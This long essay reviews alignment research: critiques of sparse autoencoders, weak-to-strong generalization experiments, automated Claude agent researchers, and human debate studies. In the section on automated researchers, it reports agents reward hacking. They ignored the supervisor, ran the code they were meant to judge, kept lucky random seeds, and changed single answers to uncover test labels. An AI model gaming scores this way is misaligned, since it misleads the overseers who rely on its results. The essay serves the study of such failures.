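Sam Marks, who researches interpretability (understanding what happens inside AI models), argued on X that DeepMind's result was more informative about interpretability in general than about SAEs. He later copied the exchange into the comments under DeepMind's post. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, he wrote, a probe using a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, DeepMind had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He didn't think there had been a very strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

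Nanda replied that this experiment alone hadn't changed his mind. SAEs had also failed several other practical tests and had many known defects, and their few successes seemed "pretty niche and contrived" or were limited to discovering things. On the experiment itself, he told Marks that anyone who justifies SAEs by their usefulness should expect them to work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if SAEs had come a close second. A large gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because the SAEs were bad or because harmful intent isn't a single concept inside the model.

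Both have a point, because they are defending different claims. If even a perfect SAE would probably fail this test, then *a*, the chance that a working method passes, is low, and the failure is weak evidence against the claim that SAEs find a model's real concepts. The objection doesn't apply to the claim that SAEs are useful for detecting harmful requests. Blaming interpretability in general instead of SAEs doesn't defend that claim either, because it extends the negative result to other interpretability methods.

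Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had said beforehand why they expected SAEs to do better and what kind of result would count in the SAEs' favour. After the failure, they wrote that they were much less sure whether even the best possible SAE should beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. People often discover such doubts only when they dislike a result, but these researchers didn't use theirs to dismiss the result, and they gave it limited weight from the start.

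Another commenter suggested that an SAE might have found the model's own concept of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the one in the datasets. An ordinary probe would match the datasets better because it learns from their labels. The commenter proposed using SAEs to predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be a fairer test of whether SAEs reveal the concepts a model uses, but a company that wants to block harmful requests still needs a classifier that matches the company's definition of harm.

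In a later message, Marks, a defender of SAEs, held positive results to the same standard, including one of his own. He listed cases where SAEs had seemed to be the best available method until somebody tried a simpler one. In his own case, he and his colleagues had used SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from short biographies. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that such successes are weaker evidence for SAEs than they first appeared, and that tasks where interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than he had thought.

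Arthur Conmy, who also worked on the DeepMind study, replied that he agreed with most of this and had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

### Readable features in models that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found similar automated scores for SAE features from trained language models and from models with random weights. If a score finds readable features in a random model, it can't be measuring what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues originally credited SAEs in the title with interpreting random models, but later changed the title to emphasize the metrics.

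Several defenders of SAEs had given the same explanation. An SAE trained on a random model still finds directions that respond to a single word, because the model receives different words as different inputs. These are easy to describe and predict, so they get good automated scores. The defenders expected people to notice that SAEs on trained models also find much richer features.

They could point to a 2023 experiment in which Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. The SAE found many features for single words, such as "file" and "nature", but most of the others responded to seemingly arbitrary text, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They judged this by inspecting the features, though, and a blind rating of features from the original and shuffled models would have been more convincing.

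The defenders' explanation is plausible, but it has a cost, because all three of the positive results described above used automated scoring of the same general kind. They did not all depend on it equally:

| | Automated scoring | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Half the passages strongly activated the direction, and half were random | Editing activations, examples |
| Bricken and colleagues | Included passages with weak and medium activations | Blind human ratings, effects on the output, examples |
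| Templeton and colleagues | The 2023 Anthropic procedure, plus ratings by Claude 3 Opus | Effects on behaviour, examples |

Cunningham and colleagues' scores are weakened the most. On their mixture of passages, a description can score well just by separating strong activations from none, which is easy for a direction that responds to one word. Their SAE directions still scored higher than the baselines under the same procedure, which shows that SAE directions are easier to describe, but not that they represent anything the model has learned.

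The Anthropic evidence about outputs is stronger because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on how they affect the model's output. If a direction that responds to Arabic text also makes the model write Arabic, its effect on the output is a separate check on what it responds to. There is no reason to expect such a match in a model with random weights.

Smith and colleagues found another problem with automated scoring, which affects any study that averages the scores of all directions equally. If most of an SAE's directions each responded to one rare pair of words, while a few uninterpretable ones were always active and did most of the reconstruction, its average score would be excellent even though almost nothing important in it could be understood. They recommend giving more weight to directions that are active more often.

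### Does readability predict usefulness?

Even a fair measure of readability might be a poor predictor of whether an SAE is useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored each SAE's readability automatically. They steered a model by adding a multiple of one SAE direction to its activations while it answered ordinary requests. Another language model judged whether the answer included the intended concept, followed the instructions and was fluent.

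The steering score combined these three ratings so that a zero on any one made the whole score zero. A model that talked about cake instead of answering the questions would therefore get no credit.

Wang and colleagues ranked the SAEs by readability and by usefulness for steering, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was about 0.30. If ties are ignored, this means that the more readable SAE in a random pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was strongest, at 0.54, among the SAEs with the fewest active directions, and was close to zero or slightly negative among those with the most.

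Wang and colleagues also found a better way to choose which directions to steer with, based on how much a direction changes the model's confidence in its next word. It improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best previous selection method of its type. This helps people who already use SAEs, but the comparison is between ways of choosing SAE directions, so it doesn't show that SAEs steer better than simpler methods. Among the directions selected this way, the link between readability and steering disappeared.

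These results are consistent with the finding that SAEs produce readable features, but they make it harder to use that finding as evidence of practical value. The random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues also make this harder, because one of them was almost as readable as a fully trained SAE.

### Hidden objectives and other discoveries

The best remaining case for SAEs is that, unlike ordinary probes, they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. DeepMind's discovery of the question marks was useful for this reason. Kantamneni and colleagues also found, from one SAE direction, that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly labelled some sentences as correct. From other directions, they found that in a dataset for recognising AI-written text, the AI text ended with a full stop more often than the human text did.

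Kantamneni and Engels later found that ordinary probes could expose the same problems if they checked which words in a large collection of text the probe responded to most. But they say this took considerably more work than using existing SAE tools, and they suspect it would fail on some datasets, such as those where the accidental clue is only the second or third most relevant pattern. Being faster is less impressive than offering a new ability, but it could still matter to someone who has to investigate a model quickly.

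Audits of models with hidden objectives are a more ambitious test of discovery. In these audits, researchers train a model to pursue an objective that it doesn't reveal, then ask other people to identify it. Smith and colleagues listed auditing among the promising uses of SAEs, and Nanda said that an audit by Marks and colleagues had partly inspired his interest in such tasks. But Marks also listed that audit among the cases with a surprisingly strong baseline. Semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning instead of their exact words, had worked well for investigating the model's training data. Marks took this to mean that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than people had realised.

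These audits are artificial, because the researchers plant the objective and know there is something to find. A real auditor wouldn't know whether a model had a hidden objective, and would need to worry about false alarms. Anyone who discounts DeepMind's test as a poor imitation of real oversight should discount a successful audit for the same reason. The artificial setup may also make the baseline look better than it would in practice. Searching the training data works only if the auditor has access to the data and it contains recognisable traces of the objective. If a model developed an objective that no training text described, semantic search might find nothing, and SAEs might then be more valuable or might fail as well.

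Supporters of SAEs now often make narrower claims than they did in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues described an "ambitious dream" of listing every feature of a model and using the list to guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone. In the discussion under DeepMind's post, one commenter compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without being told what to look for. The commenter said that such methods are good for a first look but often divide the data in unhelpful ways, and that a supervised method will probably work better once a researcher has a specific hypothesis. Someone replied in agreement, adding that people who had counted on a complete and accurate list probably did need to change their minds.

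The same reply defended a use for SAEs that doesn't depend on a complete list. It may sometimes be impossible to collect data that separates the behaviour developers want from a close imitation. For example, a model that gives the answer it believes and a model that gives the answer its supervisor believes will behave identically whenever the supervisor is right. If researchers could recognise the two mechanisms inside the model, they might be able to remove the wrong one without labelled examples of either. The work on professions and gender was a small demonstration of this, though the commenter accepted that the success of deleting gendered words had made it less convincing. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as they would otherwise put into interpretability. If it did arise, developers would have no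 suitable labels for training an ordinary linear probe, the baseline that beat SAEs in DeepMind's test.

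## Weak models supervising strong ones

Developers may have only imperfect labels for a task, from people who are right more often than not. A more capable model trained on those labels might copy the people's mistakes, or it might work out what they were trying to do and do it better than they can. In their 2023 weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested which happens, using a small language model in place of the people.

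### How the experiment works

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers, and then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the supervisor's imperfect labels for new examples. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, and its score is the ceiling, meaning how well the large model could do with perfect supervision.

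They then tested all three models on new questions with known answers. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. A student that scores 57%, below its supervisor, has a PGR of −0.15.

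PGR can exaggerate small gains. If the ceiling were only 62%, a student at 61.2% would also have a PGR of 0.6, despite beating its supervisor by 1.2 points. PGR also leaves out how well the large model would have done without the supervisor. If the large model would have scored 75% when simply asked the questions, a student at 72% would still have a PGR of 0.6, even though the training had made it worse.

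A student can outperform its supervisor because it doesn't have to learn the task from the labels. A large model has probably already learned from its original training text what makes a review positive, for example, so the labels only have to show it which knowledge to use. The supervisor's mistakes may be harder to learn because they don't match anything the model already represents. But with unlimited data and training, the student should eventually learn the mistakes too, and its PGR would fall to zero. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose and then dropped before it had seen all the training data once.

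### Language tasks, chess and chat preferences

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on three kinds of task. The first used 22 language datasets of questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second used chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. The third used data from the training of ChatGPT, and the model had to predict which of two replies human raters had preferred. A model that makes such predictions is called a *reward model*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot is trained to earn higher scores from this model.

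| Task | PGR from ordinary training on the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with the widest gaps in size, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were closer in size |
| ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but on the preference data the improvement was so small that the method largely failed. This matters because, of the three tasks, only predicting preferences is a standard step in aligning a chatbot. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without new techniques. They could not explain why the language results were so much better than the preference results.

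They then tried to improve each result. For the language tasks they added a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers when it disagrees with the supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, describes the simplest form of this loss as training the student towards a mixture of two labels:

target = (1 − α) · w + α · s

Here w is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, s is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets how much the student's answer counts. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3, the student gives 0.8, and α is 0.5. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3 and turn its yes into a no. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which is still a yes.

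This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It made smaller students slightly worse, plausibly because trusting a student's own answers only helps if those answers are good.

On chess, training a chain of models helped, with each model slightly larger than the one that labelled its data. On the preference data, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the text of the conversations without the raters' choices, which raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but they needed the correct answers to find that moment, so they call this cheating. No method worked consistently on all three tasks.

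The language results also have a less impressive explanation. Weak labels may have been enough because the largest models' knowledge was fairly easy to draw out. On many of the tasks, prompting these models with five correctly answered examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them. When the weak supervisor supplied the answers instead, fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting.

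### How the set-up differs from supervising a superhuman model

Burns and colleagues list two main disanalogies, and think both could make their results too optimistic.

One difference is that human supervisors may be easier to imitate than the small models used as supervisors in the experiment. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human text. A superhuman model trained on human labels might therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, including any mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small language models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. This trend is encouraging only if it also holds when the supervisor is human.

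The other disanalogy, mentioned earlier, is that the students had probably seen many of the tasks and their answers in human-written training text, where superhuman knowledge may not appear. To test how much this matters, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a student based on DINO, which learns from pictures without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on having seen the answers before, although recognising objects in photographs is far from superhuman knowledge.

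Burns and colleagues also measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences. They did not train a chatbot to raise its score from the student. A reward model is most likely to fail at that step, because the chatbot may find replies that the reward model wrongly rates highly. They list this as a test for later work.

If these differences mostly make the experiment easier than the real problem, it is an easy toy as defined earlier, and its failures deserve more weight than its successes. Burns and colleagues weigh their results this way, describing their successful methods as proofs of concept and treating the poor result on preferences as a warning about human feedback.

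A defender could reply that the experiment is harder than the real problem in another respect, because the gap between the smallest supervisor and GPT-4 may be much wider than the gap between people and the first models that surpass them. That would be a fair reason to discount the near-zero results on chess, where PGR improved as the gap narrowed. It would be a weak reason to discount the results on preference data, where PGR was low even across fairly small gaps.

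### Replication on open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. The test covered 25 language datasets, including the original 22. On four, every model was almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on all of the other 21. The basic finding on language tasks therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models.

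The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. It did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its own training data, and using probes on the student's activations to correct or remove suspicious labels, but none of this helped consistently.

EleutherAI warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models. The warning is justified for the confidence loss, because OpenAI had already reported that the loss helped only with much larger students. EleutherAI marked where its own models would fall on OpenAI's graph, and the loss made little difference there. The small size of EleutherAI's models doesn't undermine the main positive result, because OpenAI had found it in much larger models too.

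EleutherAI warns that even if a superhuman model generalises as its developers want, they still need to verify this, which requires a source of truth more reliable than the supervisors. This warning applies to every experiment of this kind.

Other researchers have tested tasks closer to real alignment work. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025) objected that earlier work had relied on questions with two possible answers, and reported that students also outperformed their supervisors in all three areas.

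### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiment, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. People who supervise a superhuman model will often have to judge work unlike anything they have seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested such a case by training a supervisor on ordinary photographs and having it label corrupted ones. They trained the student on those labels and tested it on corrupted photographs. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption.

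Jeon and colleagues found a similar problem with natural changes. They had the supervisor label wildlife photos, tissue images and satellite images from cameras, hospitals or periods that it had not trained on, and average PGR was about 0.02. On ordinary photographs, where nothing had changed, PGR was about 0.61, with the supervisor scoring 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%.

On text, the results were better:

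| What the supervisor learned from | What it then labelled | Student's PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | Reviews by unfamiliar people | 0.11 to 0.50, depending on the models |
| Indian medical exam questions | US medical exam questions | About 0.18 |
| Preferences for helpful replies | Preferences for harmless replies | 0.22 |
| Preferences between summaries | Preferences for human-like replies | 0.41 |

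These students still did better than their supervisors, so the paper's general claim that the basic method fails under distribution shift fits images better than text. The medical figures also need careful reading, because the smaller student's PGR of 0.18 meant an improvement of only about 0.3 points over a supervisor that scored 25.7%, with a ceiling of 27.6%.

Jeon and colleagues used AlexNet and DINO for their main image tests because Burns and colleagues had used them. Anyone who dismisses the image failures because image classifiers are weak evidence about language models must also dismiss the image experiment that Burns and colleagues offered in reply to the worry about answers in the training text. A better defence of the method is that there are alternatives to its ordinary form. Jeon and colleagues trained the student on labels from several supervisors at once and let it learn which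 to rely on. With three supervisors, average PGR on the natural image changes rose to 0.16, still far below 0.61.

Theorists also disagree about how far weak supervision can go. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, model a case in which the weak labels are systematically biased. They prove that a student trained on these labels keeps some error however much data it gets, even if the strong model first tries to correct them. An idealised procedure would remove the error, but it may not be practical for real tasks. They also cite several theories in which training on weak labels does succeed. Like the experiments, all these proofs depend on simplifying assumptions, so a reader who rejects the pessimistic theory as unrealistic needs to apply the same test to the optimistic ones.

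### Claude agents look for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to automate research on this problem. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, the kind of task on which the original method had largely failed.

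Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for a combined 800 hours over five days, which cost about $18,000. Each agent received a vague starting direction, then proposed its own ideas, ran experiments and shared the results with the others. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, so the student did almost as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

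The agents didn't have the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many attempts on data that guided the search. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times in their 2023 experiments, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process.

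The agents also engaged in *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing the intended task:

- On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the supervisor.
- On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or worked out which model had written each one and how often that model was correct.
- Agents tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
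- Agents changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

Wen and colleagues predicted none of this before they ran the agents. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was extremely low, such as about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the work, says that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

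The team may have missed other cheats. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact, reports that researchers who looked through the agents' logs often formed wrong impressions. Even if the team found every cheat, the remaining methods still benefited from unlimited scoring.

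A fairer test is whether a finished method works on a new task. The researchers took two methods from the chat task and applied them to checking maths solutions and computer code. They could adjust the methods' settings but not their components.

| | Chosen on | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | Chat preferences | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Chat preferences | 0.75 | Below 0 |

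The best method did well here. It scored 0.47 on code, about half its score on the other tasks but twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second method relied on the student's own untrained answers, which were much worse on code than on maths. But both tests used the same two Qwen models, so they are evidence of transfer to new tasks, not to larger models.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

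Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its own training systems and data about which replies people find helpful. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the "winning method" improved results by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The technical report by Wen and colleagues gives the same figure for the best configuration they tried and describes it as within the noise.

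But the technical report contradicts the claim that this was the winning method, identifying it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. Anthropic's shorter account calls it the agents' most effective method, which probably explains the press version. If the technical report is right, the method that scored 0.97 wasn't the one that failed on Sonnet 4. The 0.5 points are also not a PGR, and neither account gives the supervisor's score and the ceiling needed to calculate one for that trial.

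Anthropic tried a method that corrects the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them. The untrained strong model is first prompted to choose the better of two replies, using several wordings and both orders, to measure how strongly it favors each reply. The method also estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of examples. It then combines the model's preferences with the supervisor's labels using Bayes' rule, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats the correction with the student's help.

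Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives A a probability of 10%, the combined odds for A are (10/90) × (70/30) ≈ 0.26, or a probability of about 21%, so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives A a probability of 48%, the combined probability is about 68%, and the label stays A. A strong model with no clear preferences therefore corrects almost no labels.

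Wen and colleagues say this failed because the base model's preferences on Anthropic's data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they didn't draw out its real preferences because they only asked it to answer with a single letter, A or B. They did not let it reason first, nor did they try other ways of scoring the replies. They also give a broader reason: the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them.

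### Does the explanation also weaken the 0.97?

The narrow explanation for the failure is reasonable. A good method could easily fail if researchers asked the model for its opinion in the wrong way, and the trial on Sonnet 4 involved far less searching than the 800 hours spent on Qwen. So *a*, the chance that a working method succeeds, was fairly low, and the failure is weak evidence against the method.

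The difference in effort also makes the success weaker evidence. The agents could keep adjusting their methods until the score rose, so *b*, the chance that a method scores high without working more widely, was higher than in a single planned test. If a method needs many hours of adjustment before it works on a new model, its score afterwards is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere.

If the agents' methods exploit features of particular models and data, some of the 0.97 probably came from such features, even though the method that failed on Sonnet 4 was a different one. The results on maths and code reduce this worry, because they show that the best method's success wasn't limited to chat preferences. But it could still depend on the two Qwen models.

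The agents also relied on a server that scored them against correct answers. The target setting would have no such server. Developers could let agents search for methods on tasks with known answers and then use the best one on tasks without them, but this works only if the method transfers. The one reported attempt to move a method to a production model did not produce a clear gain.

The 0.97 is good evidence that agents can search effectively when they have a score to raise. It is much weaker evidence that a weak supervisor can bring out nearly everything a stronger model knows, and the 0.94 and 0.47 are better evidence on that question. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on completely new datasets, and Anthropic's shorter account lists the agents' dependence on particular models and data as a limitation. The researchers therefore discount their success for roughly the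 same reason they discount their failure, as the symmetric standard requires.

### The August 2026 follow-up

Anthropic's next study changed the evaluation considerably. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The changes address most of the weaknesses of the April experiment:

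| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What agents submitted | Predictions for the test questions | A trained model, without seeing the test questions |
| What guided the search | One chat-preference task | Three to five benchmarks for each kind of behaviour |
| Tests kept from the agents | Maths and code, for two methods | A hidden benchmark for each kind of behaviour, and simulated conversations |
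| Checks for cheating | Researchers disqualified the entries they caught | One monitor read the code before training and another read the agents' logs afterwards |

The agents' top methods scored higher than the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which the researchers reported as a success. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The check for lost abilities was less strict because it could reliably detect only large drops. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by around 10 points in several cases.

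The new study uses a different task from the April experiment, so it is not a repeat with better controls. No weak supervisor labels data for a strong student, and instead of PGR, the researchers measure how far a method moves a model from its original score towards a perfect one. The results therefore show that automated research can pass harder tests on problems with good benchmarks, but not whether the April result of 0.97 would have passed the same tests.

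The August study also includes a trial on a production model, again with a different design. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set brought it to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues searched directly on the large model, so they did not test whether a method found on small models transfers to it. The score also came from the same kind of simulated conversation that guided the search.

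In one of their smaller experiments, the methods agents found did not generalise when the agents raised their score on only a single benchmark. This bears on the April result because the April agents also worked on a single task, although their best method carried over to maths and, less well, to code.

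## Debate before a judge: from image pixels to reading comprehension

Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's judgement by having a second AI system look for flaws in what the first one says. Weak-to-strong training leaves that judgement as poor as it was, in the hope that the student will do better.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, a judge asks two debaters, only one of whom can win, where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of the passport, but can easily assess the point once a debater raises it.

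Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, because a liar's opponent can expose the lie. The full proposal also uses the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, but the early experiments only tested whether a debate helps a judge find the right answer.

### Why a short debate could settle a large question

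Irving and colleagues support the method with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how hard it is for computers to solve problems. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but can add and check whether a single number is prime.

Alice must say how many of her primes are below 500,000 and how many are above. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice must then split that half the same way. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about one number, which the judge checks. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have no false figure to point to.

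If the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. If a single system proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and people are less predictable judges than algorithms.

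### Four or six pixels

In the first experiment, the game with handwritten digits, the judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were copies of a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could check how the judge would react to them. One debater always argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

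| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, any wrong digit counts as a win for the liar | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded. The honest debater still did much better than in the other version, because it could choose pixels to refute one particular lie.

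Random pixels are a weak baseline, since nobody picks them to help the judge. In the debate, one player sees the whole image, wants the judge to get it right, and picks half of the pixels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having any helpful player. The experiment was meant to test whether honesty wins this game, and it shows that honesty usually does.

This is an easy toy setting, though, because a debater can only choose which pixels to show, not lie about them, and the judge has no opinions that a liar could flatter. A method could easily succeed here and still fail with people. Irving and colleagues also played an informal version in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie. They left formal tests with people to future work, and worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear.

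### Short debates about long stories

A group at New York University ran formal tests of whether debate could help people answer questions about a text without reading all of it. They used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. People with unlimited time get about 90% of the questions right. Reading a story takes about 20 minutes, and the researchers used reading time as a substitute for expertise.

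For the first study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotes from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

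The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to search the whole story and choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotes, and some saw both the quotes and the arguments. With only the story, they were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Quotes raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Adding the arguments didn't help, since accuracy was then between 67.7% and 71.7%.

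Parrish and colleagues write that the study "is not strong evidence" against debate in general. They suggest that the arguments may have failed because the writers worked independently and didn't respond to each other. They also dislike the artificial time limit, but in a pilot, changing it from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, tested the first explanation. New writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them five minutes for each judgement, and allowed them to abstain. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with quotes alone, 72.8% with the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more generously,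 the final figures were 66.7% with quotes alone and 64.7% with arguments. None of the differences between judges who saw arguments and judges who didn't was statistically significant.

Sloppy writing is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read a sample and gave the arguments an average rating above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly addressed the argument they were meant to rebut.

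### Predictions made before the longer debates

In the blog post *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, the group's leader, Bowman (2022), called the first result "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice. He added that it shouldn't change anyone's view unless they cared about this "constrained/trivial application".

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, commented that he strongly suspected debates with several turns could handle these questions, and that it would be "a pretty significant update" about debate or human reasoning if they couldn't. He stated before the result what a failure would mean, as the symmetric standard calls for, but he didn't say how many turns would be a fair test. The two-turn study failed later that year, but its one round of rebuttals was fairly simple, and Christiano had also written that the debates might have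 to become quite complicated.

Another commenter, Beth Barnes, was less hopeful. She had tried debates about a short story and concluded that they wouldn't work robustly. People often can't say why they think a text implies something, so they can't defend the interpretation in a debate.

After the two-turn study, Bowman wrote that his group was "still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task", at least with limited time and discussion. The group planned to try other settings quickly and drop those that failed. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but it makes a later success weaker evidence because, as discussed earlier, that success would be picked from several attempts. The group published these two failures, so readers can at least count them.

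### Longer debates about a hidden story

The group's next published test, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), uses the same dataset with a different kind of debate. The judge never sees the story, only the short quotes that the debaters choose to reveal. This *information gap* stands in for superior ability. Each debater can write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes, which the software marks as genuine. The judge can question the debaters and decides when to end the debate.

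For comparison, the researchers invented *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert. The expert argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. Michael and colleagues present it as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which one system is trained to please a rater who can't check its claims.

Judges earned a score for each session:

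score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice scores −0.42 after ending at 80% for the right answer, or −2.42 after ending at 80% for the wrong one. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1.

The 19 participants included 12 members of the university's debating team and six of the researchers. They took turns as debaters and judges in 413 sessions, some of which used GPT-4 as the expert:

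| | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
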